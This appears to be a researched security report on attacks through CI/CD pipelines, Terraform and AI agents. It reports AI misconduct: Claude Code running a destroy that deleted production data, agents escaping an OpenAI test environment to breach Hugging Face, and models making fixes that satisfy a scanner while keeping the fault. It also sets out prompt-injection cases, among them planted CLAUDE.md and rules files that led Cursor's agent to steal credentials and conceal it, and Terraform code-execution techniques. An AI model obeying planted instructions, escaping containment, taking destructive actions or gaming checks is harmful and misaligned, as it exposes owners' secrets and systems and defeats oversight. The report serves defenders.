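Many owners have replaced cloud passwords stored in GitHub with OIDC, the system that RyotaK exploited in Anthropic's action. They configure the cloud provider to trust the pipeline's identity. GitHub gives the job a signed token identifying the job's repository and branch. The provider checks the signature and these details, then issues temporary credentials for a role, a set of permissions in the cloud account.

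This leaves no permanent password to steal. But the provider checks only which job is requesting access, and can't determine whether the job's code came from the owner or from a poisoned cache. Whoever controls a trusted job gets all the access its role allows. In 2024, Khan found an early example in a project of the security company Chainguard. A tightly restricted workflow shared a cache with a release workflow, whose Google Cloud role had access to the key that signed the project's releases.

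A group that Google tracks as UNC6426 exploited this kind of trust in a real attack. The attack began with a malicious version of nx, a popular npm package. Wiz reports that the package installed a program that searched developers' computers for credentials with the help of an AI coding tool already installed there. This gave the group a developer's GitHub token, which it used to collect more secrets from the victim's pipelines.

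The group then used the trust between GitHub and Amazon's cloud to get temporary credentials. Malpedia's *UNC6426*, an entry in a catalogue of attackers and malware, identifies the weak point as a role named GitHub-Actions-CloudFormation, which had far more permissions than it needed. (CloudFormation is Amazon's tool for creating infrastructure from templates.) The group used this role to create a new administrator role. It copied files from the victim's storage and destroyed data in the victim's production systems, according to Google, as quoted by The Hacker News (2026). The group went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud within 72 hours.

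Neither case involved a pipeline agent, but the second half of the UNC6426 attack requires only control of a job that the cloud trusts. A hijacked agent with a shell in a deployment workflow would give an attacker that control from the start.

### Projects that install the output

Cline removed caches from its publishing workflows on 9 February, the day Khan published. After the unauthorised release eight days later, it also replaced its permanent npm token with OIDC. npm now accepts a release only from the right workflow, using a credential that soon expires, so a forgotten token could no longer be used weeks later.

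An attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, shows why Cline needed both changes. TanStack already published through OIDC. On 10 May 2026, an attacker opened a pull request that started a workflow under pull_request_target and poisoned the shared cache. The next day, maintainers merged unrelated changes, which started the release workflow while the malicious files were still in the cache. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, the attacker's code took the OIDC token from the runner's memory and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. The attacker didn't steal an npm password or alter the release workflow, and npm accepted the packages because they came from the job it was configured to trust.

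Those packages carried the attack to other organisations. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the malware ran automatically on installation, on developers' computers and in pipelines. It collected cloud, GitHub and npm credentials. It also looked for other packages the victim maintained and tried to republish them with the malware inside, so each infected maintainer could spread it further.

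Outside researchers noticed the malicious TanStack packages within about 20 minutes, partly because the malware accidentally broke some tests. Cline's unauthorised release was live for about eight hours. Any pipeline that installed it in that time would have run the attacker's command in the same environment as its own secrets, even if its owner had never used an AI agent.

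## How can infrastructure-as-code be altered, and what follows?

A hijacked agent can alter infrastructure-as-code by editing the templates in a repository, by pointing Terraform to a module or plugin that the attacker controls, or by adding code that runs while Terraform computes its plan. An edited template doesn't change the infrastructure until a person or a pipeline applies it, but code that runs during planning often needs no approval and can steal the credentials Terraform uses to manage the cloud account.

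### From an edited line to an open port

Suppose a company's template contains a firewall rule that lets administrators log in to a server only from the office network. A hijacked agent edits one line so that the rule accepts connections from any address on the internet. *GitFlops* (Ward, 2024) examined five platforms that automate Terraform and found that they all handle such an edit in roughly the same way.

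| Stage | What happens to the firewall rule | What a reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | The agent changes the address range on a branch and opens a pull request | The old line and the new one |
| Plan | An automated job compares the edited file with the existing infrastructure and posts the result as a comment | One firewall rule to update, with its old and new ranges |
| Review | An engineer approves or rejects the change | The edited line and the plan, for the last time before the port opens |
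| Apply | Terraform has the cloud provider change the rule | A log entry reporting a successful update |
| State | Terraform records the new range in its state file | Nothing unusual, because later plans find no difference |

The state file is Terraform's record of everything it manages. Terraform needs it to link a rule in the template to the same rule in the cloud account. During the plan stage, Terraform updates this record by reading the real objects, compares the record with the template, and lists the actions that would make the two match.

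Once Terraform has applied the edit, the template, the state file and the real firewall all match. If an administrator then closes the port by hand in the cloud account, Terraform will propose reopening it because the template still specifies an open port. The port can therefore reopen unless someone also corrects the template. If an attacker instead opens the port directly in the cloud account, the next plan will normally propose closing it.

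Pipelines differ in what starts the apply stage. In the process Ward describes, an engineer starts it by posting a comment. Frank explains in *Terraform CI code execution restrictions* that the pipeline at Mercari, a Japanese online marketplace, applies a change once it reaches the main branch. In a pipeline like Mercari's, the rules for merging also determine who can change the infrastructure, so an agent that can merge without review can open the port by itself.

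Terraform also doesn't always carry out the plan that was approved. Some pipelines save the reviewed plan and apply that exact file. Others compute a new plan at the apply stage, which can differ from the approved one if someone has changed the infrastructure or an outside module in the meantime.

### Permissions, network rules and logging

The firewall edit exposes one server, but an edit to permissions can be worse because it can give the attacker a way back in that doesn't depend on the agent. Mitiga's *The Take-Home Test* (2026) lists the usual ways an intruder keeps access to a cloud account: extra access keys, new users, new roles, and trust relationships with outside identity systems. A Terraform template can create all of these, including an administrator role like the one UNC6426 made for itself.

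Turning off logging removes the record of what the attacker does next, though it gives them no new access. The change is easy to explain in a pull request because logs cost money to store and engineers regularly cut them back.

The plan lists each of these changes, so a reviewer who sees a firewall rule open to every address, or a new administrator role, has a good chance of stopping the change. The reviewer is less likely to catch it when the plan contains hundreds of routine changes, or when the attacker picks a setting whose effect isn't obvious from its name.

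An attacker can also use one of Terraform's own features to hide a value. According to *Manage sensitive data in your configuration*, a guide from Terraform's developer, HashiCorp, a variable can be marked as sensitive. Terraform then prints a placeholder in its plan instead of the variable's value, and does the same for any setting that uses the variable. The feature is meant to keep passwords off the screen, but if a hijacked agent passed the firewall's address range through such a variable, the plan would show that the rule was changing but not the new range. The range might still be visible in the edited files, so a reviewer who also read those could catch it.

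### Code that runs before anyone approves

Terraform's plan stage starts other programs on the runner, and those programs can do whatever the runner allows. Engineers generally think of the stage as read-only, which is true only in the sense that Terraform itself doesn't change the infrastructure while planning.

Terraform connects to Amazon, Google and other services through plugins called providers, which are ordinary programs that it downloads and runs. Anyone can publish one in the public registry. Ward wrote a provider, for a fictitious cloud service, that opened a remote-control connection to his own computer as soon as Terraform loaded it, even if only for planning.

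An attacker can also run code without writing a provider, by adding a data source to a template. Data sources look up information that Terraform needs, such as the name of the current cloud region. HashiCorp publishes an official provider with a data source called "external", which runs a program named in the template and reads what it prints. The program can be a script in the same folder as the template, so an attacker can put both in one pull request. Terraform has to run the script to finish the plan, since the plan may depend on the script's output.

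Ward tried this on Terraform Cloud, HashiCorp's hosted service, using a mock project and the default settings. He created a branch, added a script and opened a pull request. The service started a plan automatically, without anyone's approval, and the script gave him control of the machine running it. He found Amazon credentials on that machine, which Terraform would also use for the apply stage. Because Terraform needs broad access to manage an account, Ward thinks such credentials would probably give an attacker control of the whole account.

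All five platforms were vulnerable to this attack in their default configuration. HashiCorp and Atlantis, an open-source tool, already warned about it in their documentation, and the other three added warnings after Ward contacted them. His tests date from November 2024, so some defaults may have changed since. The tests also required write access, because they started from a branch inside the repository. An outsider wouldn't normally have that access, but a pipeline agent that prepares pull requests often does.

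McBride (2025), in *Terraform Cloud token abuse turns speculative plan into remote code execution*, reports using the same weakness against a real company that had hired his team to test its defences. The team had taken over a desktop support administrator's account and found a Terraform Cloud token. The target projects accepted changes only through a version control system such as GitHub, so Terraform rejected changes applied from the command line, and the team had no access to the repository.

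The token did allow plans, a permission HashiCorp intends for people who may propose changes but need someone else's approval to make them. The team used their own computer to write a new template that named the target project and included an external data source, which called their script. When they ran a plan, the script ran on Terraform Cloud's machine and gave them the project's cloud credentials. An intruder with those credentials can change the infrastructure directly, without a pull request, a review or an apply.

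The credentials for Google's cloud lasted only about an hour, which is long enough to create a permanent account. McBride's team worked by hand, without AI. A hijacked agent with a shell could follow the same steps if its runner held a Terraform token. An agent that could only open pull requests could also follow them if the pipeline automatically runs a Terraform plan on each request.

How much the attacker gains depends on the plan job's credentials. Frank notes that planning requires only read access to the infrastructure, while applying requires write access. A pipeline that gives both stages the same credentials, as Ward's did, lets anyone who can start a plan gain write access. Read access alone is still valuable to an attacker because it often exposes stored passwords.

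### What the plan leaves out

A Terraform plan describes changes to resources but not the programs that Terraform ran to work them out, so a malicious provider or data source can run without leaving anything suspicious in the plan. For example, a script could collect credentials and then return the harmless value that the template expected. Because this happens before a reviewer sees the plan, rejecting the pull request wouldn't undo the theft.

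Terraform also has provisioners, which run commands when it creates or destroys a resource. Some run them on the machine where Terraform is running, and others on the newly created server. Provisioners don't run during planning, so a review before the apply stage can still stop them. But in tests around 2022, Frank found that the machine-readable plan includes the command only if it is fixed text. If the command contains a variable, Terraform lists only the variable names, so an automated policy that inspects the plan has no command to check. Newer versions may show more.

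Scripts create a similar gap. If an attacker edits a setup script that a template runs, the template doesn't change, and the plan may look the same as before. The edit appears among the pull request's changed files, but a reviewer who relies on the plan will miss it, as will an owner who requires careful review only for files with Terraform's extension.

### Why the lock file covers providers but not modules

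A template usually depends on code from elsewhere. Besides providers, it may use modules, which are reusable sets of templates. For example, a module might set up a complete private network so that a team doesn't have to describe every part of it. When a template refers to a remote module, Terraform downloads the module's files and treats them as part of the configuration, so they can create roles, open ports or include an external data source.

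Terraform protects its providers with a lock file, as described in HashiCorp's *Dependency Lock File*. The first time a project installs a provider, Terraform records the exact version and a set of checksums, which are short codes computed from the package's contents. On later installations, it recomputes the checksum and stops with an error if the result doesn't match. If an attacker replaces a published provider with a malicious package under the same version number, projects that already have the genuine checksum will reject it.

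The lock file does nothing similar for remote modules. Terraform doesn't record which version of a module it chose, and it picks the newest version the template allows each time it installs the modules. A project that accepts a range of versions can therefore receive new code without any edit to its own repository. An exact version number in the template makes Terraform request the same version every time. eSecurity Planet's *Coder Registry Compromise* points out that this doesn't prove the registry is supplying that version's original contents. OpenTofu's *Dependency lock* describes the same gap in OpenTofu, an open-source alternative that grew out of Terraform.

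Even for providers, the lock file offers limited protection when an attacker controls the agent. Terraform uses what HashiCorp calls "trust on first use": it accepts whatever package it receives the first time and rejects only later packages that differ. If a hijacked agent adds a malicious provider, the provider's checksums are also added to the lock file, and Terraform then accepts the package as genuine. The lock file should be kept in the repository, where a reviewer can see the new entry, but it consists mostly of long, random-looking strings that few people read.

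An attacker can change a module's source by editing the address on one line. They could choose a name close to the original, or keep the official name and select an old version with a known flaw. The plan would show any resources the replacement added, but not a script it ran.

### Fourteen hours of altered modules at Coder

On 31 August 2026, an attacker supplied altered modules to companies through Coder's registry, without touching the companies' own repositories. Companies use Coder's software to give their programmers ready-made work environments. These environments are described in Terraform templates, for which the registry offers modules.

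In its own account of the incident, Coder (2026) reports that the attacker compromised a key for Cloudflare, the service that directs visitors to the registry, and used it to send some of the traffic to a malicious server from 07:35 to 21:45 UTC. Wiz's *Coder module registry compromise leads to credential stealing malware distribution* explains that only some requests were affected because the attacker had added their own servers alongside the genuine ones in the pool that answered for the registry.

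The altered modules contained an external data source labelled "telemetry", a word that usually refers to harmless usage statistics. It ran a script that looked for credentials and sent them to a web address resembling one of Coder's. According to Wiz, the script targeted keys for cloud accounts, AI tools and CI/CD systems, along with environment variables, configuration files and possibly terminal command history.

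A company was exposed if it created or updated a template during those hours. If it had turned off the cache that stores modules locally, it could also be exposed when a programmer started a new work environment. According to Wiz, environments built from an affected template were also a risk, so the danger could continue after Coder had removed the malicious servers. Coder has since released a version that clears stored templates.

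Coder says that the attacker didn't compromise Coder's own code or Google Cloud systems. An outside firm, Coalition Incident Response, reviewed the case and confirmed Coder's findings about its scope. The account describes what the modules would do on a customer's system but doesn't give the number of customers who installed them or lost credentials. Coder advised customers to search their network logs for connections to the attacker's address, which suggests that each customer had to find out for itself whether it was affected.

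The attacker needed only one stolen key, not a hijacked agent, but the case is still good evidence about the weaknesses an agent could exploit. It confirms that attackers have used an external data source in practice, not only in tests. It also shows that review can fail completely when the tampering happens at the source, because nothing in any customer's repository changed and there was no pull request to reject. An agent that redirected a module to another address would at least leave a visible edit.

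### Why state files hold secrets

Terraform needs a record of the settings it used to create a database, including the initial password, to determine whether the database needs changing. It also needs a record of other resources' settings, which may include a token or key. HashiCorp says that Terraform writes these values to its state and plan files, and that a state file on a local disk is plain text. AWS's *Protecting sensitive data in the Terraform state file* gives the same warning. A pipeline that saves a plan file to apply later may therefore be saving passwords as well.

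Terraform still stores values marked as sensitive in its state and plan files, and anyone who can open those files can read them. One Terraform command also prints sensitive outputs in full if the user requests a particular format. Versions 1.10 and 1.11 introduced ways to use values without writing them to these files, but the template has to be written to use them and the provider has to support them, so older projects don't benefit until someone rewrites them.

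Many teams keep Terraform state in encrypted storage outside the repository. This protects it from someone who steals the disk or downloads the code. It protects less against a hijacked agent in a Terraform job, because the job has to read the state to plan changes.

The state file is also an inventory of what Terraform has built, whereas templates describe what a company intends to build and may be spread over dozens of files. An intruder can use the state file to find the databases, storage and accounts worth attacking next.

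### A job applicant's agent and the Terraform state

Mitiga, a cloud security company, describes a case in which a hijacked agent searched for this inventory. A developer received what appeared to be a coding test from a recruiter. The test's repository had no malware, but alongside a working web application and documentation it contained instructions for coding agents. These were in a CLAUDE.md file, a Cursor rules file and hidden HTML comments in the documentation.

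The developer opened the project in Cursor, which could run commands without asking, and asked how to run it locally. The agent then took the following steps:

1. It read the planted instructions.
2. It opened the file holding the developer's Amazon credentials and checked which account they belonged to.
3. It read the settings for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines, to find which clusters the developer could reach.
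4. It listed the Terraform workspaces and the resources in the Terraform state.
5. It searched the project's files for words such as "secret", "token" and "key".
6. It sent what it had found to the attacker through an outside tool that the repository had told it to use.

All this took 1 minute and 51 seconds. The planted text also included an instruction not to mention the check, so the developer saw little of what the agent was doing. Security software on the computer raised no alarm because developers run the same commands every day.

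Listing the Terraform state this way prints resource names but no passwords, so the agent learned which resources existed without gaining more credentials. Mitiga considers the key from the second step the most serious loss. It was a permanent key for a CI/CD service account with access to production systems, and it kept working after the theft regardless of what anyone did to the developer's computer.

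Mitiga says an attacker could use the stolen key to alter templates or pipelines if the key's permissions allowed, but it doesn't report that anyone did. It presents the case as a real incident without naming the victim, so readers have only its account to go on, and it sells products for detecting this kind of attack. Each step is plausible, and most resemble what researchers have got agents to do in published tests.

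### Would automated checks notice?

Many pipelines scan their templates before applying them. A scanner such as Checkov checks each resource against a list of rules, for example that storage must be encrypted or that servers must not accept logins from anywhere on the internet. Such a tool is good at finding changes like the edited firewall rule from the start of this section. A role that trusts an unfamiliar company's account is harder to detect, because the scanner usually has no information about which accounts the owner trusts.

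A change can also satisfy the scanner without being safe. Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) studied this in *TerraProbe* by asking three models to repair faulty templates. For each repair, they gave the model a complete template and one Checkov warning and asked for a minimal fix. Each model made 96 repairs, 28 to templates in which the researchers had planted a single fault and 68 to templates from real projects. The researchers reran Checkov on each repaired template, then had Terraform compute a plan for it, using invented credentials, and compared the plan with the original.

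Where the comparison was possible, human reviewers judged whether the repair removed the fault. The last column covers 14 real-world repairs by each model.

| Model | Warning gone | No Checkov warnings left | Valid plan | Fault still present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83.3% | 10.4% | 39.6% | 10 of 14 |
| GPT-4o | 89.6% | 8.3% | 43.8% | 9 of 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 12.5% | 48.0% | 8 of 14 |

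Alsaid and colleagues call a repair that clears the warning but leaves the fault a "deceptive fix", though nothing in the study suggests that the models meant to deceive anyone. In the typical case, according to the paper, a policy used a wildcard character to grant access to every resource. The model rearranged the policy to put the wildcard where Checkov didn't check for it, and the access stayed as broad as before.

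The rates of 57 to 71 per cent are less general than they look, because nine of Gemini's ten false repairs involved a single Checkov rule, CKV2_AWS_11. The rates may reflect a weakness in that rule more than a general tendency of the models. The paper describes the rule as one about wildcard permissions, but in Checkov's catalogue the identifier appears to belong to a rule about recording network traffic, so the description of those nine repairs may be wrong.

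The result also comes from a small sample, because most real-world templates lacked parts they depended on and couldn't produce a plan in the test environment. When the researchers supplied substitutes, they could assess another 31 of Gemini's repairs. Of these, 28 removed the fault, three failed to clear the warning, and none were false. Adding those 31 to the original 14, which the paper's totals suggest is valid, lowers the share of false repairs from 71 per cent to 22 per cent. For the planted faults, every Gemini repair that the reviewers could assess was genuine.

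TerraProbe shows that a template can pass Checkov and produce a valid plan but still contain the fault. It doesn't establish how often this happens. The possibility alone may be enough for an attacker, because a hijacked agent could submit a pull request described as a security fix, and the scanner would report that the warning had gone. The researchers list this kind of attacker among the threats, but they didn't test one, and they used older models.

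### Planted flaws among ordinary ones

Scanners give many warnings on infrastructure templates, even those written by humans, so a warning about a malicious change can be hard to notice. Shaw ran three scanners over 634 human-written templates and found an average of 2.66 warnings per resource, with a median of 1. Templates with twenty or more resources had 1.10 warnings per resource. At that rate, a template with twenty resources would start with about 22 warnings, and one malicious setting might add one or two. These would be easier to notice if the pipeline reported only new warnings instead of the full list.

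Templates written by models add to the warnings. Among files of similar size, Shaw found 3.2 to 3.9 times as many warnings per resource in the output of the 12 model configurations as in the human templates. The ratio isn't a clean measure of how much worse the models are, because the human templates were written for different tasks, some were teaching examples, and many of the models' tasks asked for an insecure setting. But models from six vendors all produced more warnings per resource than the human templates had.

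The gap was widest for the smallest templates, at 4.9 times the human rate for files with one resource. For files with twenty or more, it was 1.4 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Shaw argues that this pattern is bad for safety because short snippets look obviously correct and get the least attention. That is a reasonable guess, but the study didn't measure how carefully people review templates of different sizes. If it is right, an attacker would benefit from keeping a malicious edit small.

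Another benchmark suggests that careful instructions often fail to make models write secure templates. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, asked seven models to write templates for 17 tasks involving Amazon's cloud. When the request didn't mention security, no valid template from Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Checkov. When the request named the specific rules to satisfy, Claude Opus 4 passed in 23.1 per cent of cases and the other two in under 2 per cent.

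A template passed only if it broke no Checkov rules, a strict standard that many safe templates would also fail. When the request contained detailed instructions, 92.5 per cent of the same Claude templates passed a second scanner, Trivy, though Vargas and colleagues counted only its findings of medium severity or above. An owner who let Checkov block every template that triggered a warning would reject most of what these models write. The owner would probably switch off some rules or treat the warnings as advice, and either choice would make it easier for a hijacked agent to get harmful changes through.

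Human reviewers aren't a simple substitute. Shaw asked three cloud-security practitioners to judge, among other things, whether sample tasks from the benchmark were relevant tests of security. Their agreement on that question was barely better than chance. This suggests that experts differ on which infrastructure choices deserve scrutiny, but it doesn't measure how well they would spot a planted flaw, because they rated task descriptions, not finished templates.

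### Deletion, and the missing case

An attacker may prefer to destroy infrastructure instead of quietly changing it. In July 2025, someone got a malicious change into the public code of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, and Amazon released it in an extension for the VS Code editor. The change contained a prompt that told the assistant, running on a developer's own computer, to delete the user's files and to delete cloud resources directly with Amazon's command-line tool, without editing an infrastructure template. Amazon said in its security bulletin that a syntax error had kept the code from running and that it had changed nothing in customers' accounts.

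Agents can cause the same damage without an attacker. In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, described how Claude Code had deleted the site's production infrastructure through Terraform. His new computer didn't have the state file, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began creating duplicates. After he supplied the old state file, the agent ran Terraform's destroy command, which removes everything listed in that file. This deleted a database with about two and a half years of students' work, which Amazon's support staff later restored. The agent did this without editing a template, and so could an attacker who can choose the state file and run one command.

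None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a hijacked pipeline agent altering live infrastructure by changing the templates that define it. UNC6426 and the attacker at Coder used stolen credentials. Mitiga's agent was hijacked, but it ran on a developer's computer and only read files. Each part of such an attack has worked separately: outsiders have taken control of pipeline agents, agents with write access have changed repositories, and Terraform applies what a repository contains. But infrastructure repositories are usually private, so a company that suffered the complete attack might be the only one to know about it.

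## How fast do these attacks move?

An AI agent can finish the steps it controls in minutes, but a whole attack often takes hours or days because the attacker also has to wait for jobs to run and people to act. It is therefore hard to tell from the total duration what made an attack fast or slow. Dividing that time into deciding, executing, waiting and the defender's response helps.

Deciding is the time an attacker spends reading the result of one step and choosing the next. Executing is the time the commands take to run. Waiting is time lost to things outside the attacker's control, such as a scheduled release job or a maintainer's approval. The defender's response lasts from the first harmful step until someone has noticed the attack, revoked the stolen credentials and shut the attacker out. It overlaps with the other three and can continue long after the attacker has finished.

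AI mostly reduces the time attackers spend deciding what to do next. A person who breaks into an unfamiliar server may need several minutes to read its files and work out the next command, while a model needs seconds. A download takes as long for an agent as for a person, although several agents can work in parallel. An agent also can't make a scheduled job run sooner. In the Cline case, the attacker probably waited about 22 hours for a nightly release.

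However, the victim's own agent can shorten the attacker's wait. An attacker who filed a malicious issue used to have to wait for a maintainer to read it. A pipeline agent starts work soon after the issue arrives, even at night and on weekends.

### The baseline: 29 minutes to the next system

Security companies measure intruders' speed by breakout time, the time from first access to the first move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026), a company that investigates break-ins, reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says the average was 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year.

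These figures are the best available baseline for human intruders, but they don't describe people working without help. CrowdStrike says attackers of all kinds used AI during 2025, and the 27-second breakout was probably scripted. Breakout time also excludes everything after the first move, so it doesn't show how quickly an intruder found anything worth stealing. In one intrusion from the same research, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in, according to SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

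### hackerbot-claw and the takeover of Trivy

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked the workflows of at least seven public repositories. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) reconstructed the campaign for StepSecurity from pull requests and job logs. The account tried to make a runner download and execute a script in six of the repositories, and tried to hijack an AI reviewer in the seventh.

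| Target | Where the attacker put the instructions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of Go software | A quality-check program | The code ran and sent out the repository token |
| Akri, a cloud-software project | A script that updates version numbers | The code ran |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | The name of a branch | The code probably ran |
| DataDog's scanner for infrastructure templates | The names of files | The code probably ran |
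| Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner | A setup step | The code ran, and the attacker stole an access token and took over the repository |
| RustPython, a Python interpreter | The name of a branch | The runner started the command, but it failed before downloading the script |
| Ambient Code's platform | CLAUDE.md | Claude refused |

Sharma's article gives three totals for the successful attacks: at least four, five out of seven, and at least six. He added to it while the campaign was still going on, which probably explains the differences. Counting the first four rows gives four, adding Trivy gives five, and adding RustPython gives six if a command that started but failed counts as code execution. The best single answer is five, but only three have direct evidence. For Microsoft and DataDog, Sharma relies mainly on unexplained pauses in the logs. A step in Microsoft's log that should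 take milliseconds took 2 minutes and 38 seconds, long enough to download and run a script.

The Trivy attack was the most damaging. The attacker's code ran at 03:28 UTC on 28 February in a workflow that used the pull_request_target trigger and had access to a personal access token. Nineteen minutes later, the attacker used the stolen token to push a commit directly to the repository. Aqua says the attacker also made the repository private, deleted every release from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1, and uploaded a suspicious file to Trivy's editor extension on OpenVSX.

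Nineteen minutes is short, but the attacker may not have needed to hurry, because a personal access token doesn't expire when a job ends. It could have worked the next day if nobody had revoked it. At awesome-go, the attacker stole a repository token instead and had only minutes to use it before the job ended. Sharma reports no changes to the project's code.

Getting that far had taken six pull requests over 18 hours. The first four failed because of problems fetching the code, and the last two worked. The attempts averaged more than three hours apart, which is slow for a system that can choose its next step in seconds. The account's activity log lists separate sessions, so the operator may have run the system only from time to time.

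The evidence that hackerbot-claw was an AI is its own profile, which described it as "an autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5". The range of techniques fits that description but would also fit a person using scripts and an AI assistant. The profile asked for cryptocurrency donations, which gave the owner a reason to exaggerate.

### The reviewer that refused

Ambient Code used Claude to review contributions. Its workflow ran on the pull_request_target trigger, checked out an outside contributor's version of the project and let any GitHub user start the agent. The attacker replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with a request to add a message to the README, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request.

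Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the file, refused, and warned the maintainers at the top of its review. The attacker then opened another pull request with similar instructions worded as ordinary review guidelines. Claude refused again, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39. Because Claude responded during the review, the project didn't depend on a person noticing the attack in time.

Sharma calls Claude's detection the only defence that worked in the campaign. He notes that the workflow limited Claude to four commands for reading pull requests, commenting on them and listing issues. Those limits would have stopped the commit even if Claude had agreed to make it, but not the false approval, because commenting was permitted.

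Claude Sonnet 4.5 had followed the planted files in GitInject, but the refusals don't show that the next version solved the problem. The attacker asked Ambient Code's reviewer to vandalise a file and approve the attacker's own work, which was much easier to recognise as malicious than GitInject's request to skip one type of check.

### Six busy minutes in a 69-minute intrusion

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that the cloud-security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. The attacker got in through Marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a browser. A known flaw let anyone who could reach an unpatched copy open a command line on its server. From there the attacker stole keys to an Amazon cloud account, used them to fetch a login key, and logged in to a gateway server that led to an internal database.

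| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | The attacker connects to Marimo |
| 18:24:14 | The attacker starts collecting credentials |
| About 18:38 | The Marimo session ends |
| 19:26:31 | The attacker first uses a stolen Amazon key |
| 19:30:30 | The attacker logs in to the gateway server |
| 19:32:23 | The attacker runs the last recorded database query |

Clark says the attack took under an hour, but his timestamps span almost 69 minutes. He records no activity for 48 of those minutes, between the end of the Marimo session and the first use of the Amazon key. He suggests the attacker was moving the stolen credentials from one set of tools to another during this gap, though he gives its length as four minutes rather than 48.

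This was a slow intrusion by CrowdStrike's measure. The attacker took about 63 minutes to reach the Amazon account and 67 to reach the gateway, more than twice the average breakout time. After the pause, however, the attacker moved very fast, getting from the first use of the Amazon key to the database in less than six minutes. The work on the gateway and database took 113 seconds.

The gaps between blocks of commands in that last stage show roughly how long the attacker took to decide what to do next. Clark prints five of the eight blocks, and they are between 8 and 22 seconds apart. In one of those intervals, the attacker took the database password from a file and used it in the next block. A person could do the same, but would struggle to read the output and write new commands that quickly several times in a row.

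Clark infers from the commands that an AI was in control during this stage. One block begins with a note in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do", which looks like part of a model's planning. The commands also put markers between their results and cut off long output, which helps a program that has to read everything as one piece of text.

His argument about the database is weaker. He says the attacker guessed that a table called "credential" existed, based on what such databases usually contain, and copied it. But the attacker had asked for a list of the tables eight seconds earlier and could have read the name there. An AI probably wrote these commands as it went along, but it is unclear how much a person directed it, especially during the first hour.

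### 17,600 actions at Hugging Face

The most detailed timeline comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026, AI agents that had left a test environment at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident shows how quickly agents can move through a company's infrastructure, although it wasn't a hijack in the sense used here, because no outsider had planted instructions for them.

Hugging Face's forensic timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is an average of one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. The pace varied, and Hugging Face's animated replay of the incident, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), shows a spike on the third day.

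The agents got in through the pipeline that processes the datasets users upload. One flaw let them read files on the machine processing the datasets, including its secrets, and another let them run their own code. That code first ran in a single pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs a program. From there they gained full administrator rights on the underlying machines in 4 hours and 53 minutes, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). Willison reports that they went from that pod to control of several clusters in under 13 hours.

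The decisive step must have taken very little of that time. Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test* explains that an internal service used the same identity on several clusters, with administrator rights on each. The agents spent hours finding that identity, and once they could use it, they gained control of two clusters within one second.

Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, but the rest were enough to open a path. Hugging Face emphasises how many paths such agents can test and how fast they can replace failed ones. A human team might have found the same path, but thousands of failed attempts would have taken it far more working time.

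Hugging Face had the information to react earlier. Its monitoring tools detected the intrusion and connected the separate signals, but the system didn't raise the alert's severity as it should have, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Anzenna adds that the alert never paged anyone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agents spread into its internal clusters over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

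AI also sped up part of the response. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the attack's log, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. The analysis showed what the attackers had done, but Hugging Face still didn't know which model had been behind the attack when it published its disclosure on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action.

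### How much of this is new?

Ordinary scripts can already spread an attack faster than defenders can follow by hand. The Shai-Hulud worms spread through npm in 2025 without needing a model to choose each step. A script stole a maintainer's npm token, published infected versions of the maintainer's other packages, and repeated the process on the machines of other maintainers who installed them. The TanStack malware spread similarly, and its six-minute burst of releases was faster than anything in the hackerbot-claw campaign.

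Scripts can also make so many attempts that an attack works even when most of them fail. The prt-scan campaign sent more than 500 pull requests and succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. A rate just under 10 per cent would still mean about 50 successes, and each failed pull request takes the attacker almost no effort.

hackerbot-claw's record of five successes against seven targets looks far better, but the two rates aren't comparable. The account scanned for workflows with known weaknesses before it attacked, and nobody outside knows how many repositories it rejected. Sharma's list may also be missing targets where an attempt failed without attracting attention.

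The techniques weren't new either. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* argues that none of the main steps in the Hugging Face intrusion would have surprised a security tester in 2015. hackerbot-claw used types of workflow flaw that researchers had described years earlier. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls the Hugging Face attack very sophisticated. This is consistent with Akamai's point, because combining many familiar steps can still take considerable skill.

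Attackers can now adapt without a person deciding each step. A script that meets an unexpected error usually stops or tries the fallback its author wrote, but the agents at Hugging Face tried something else, thousands of times. Clark argues that this mainly changes the cost of an attack. To add an unfamiliar target, an attacker who relies on scripts has to pay for engineering work, while one with an agent pays for more use of the model.

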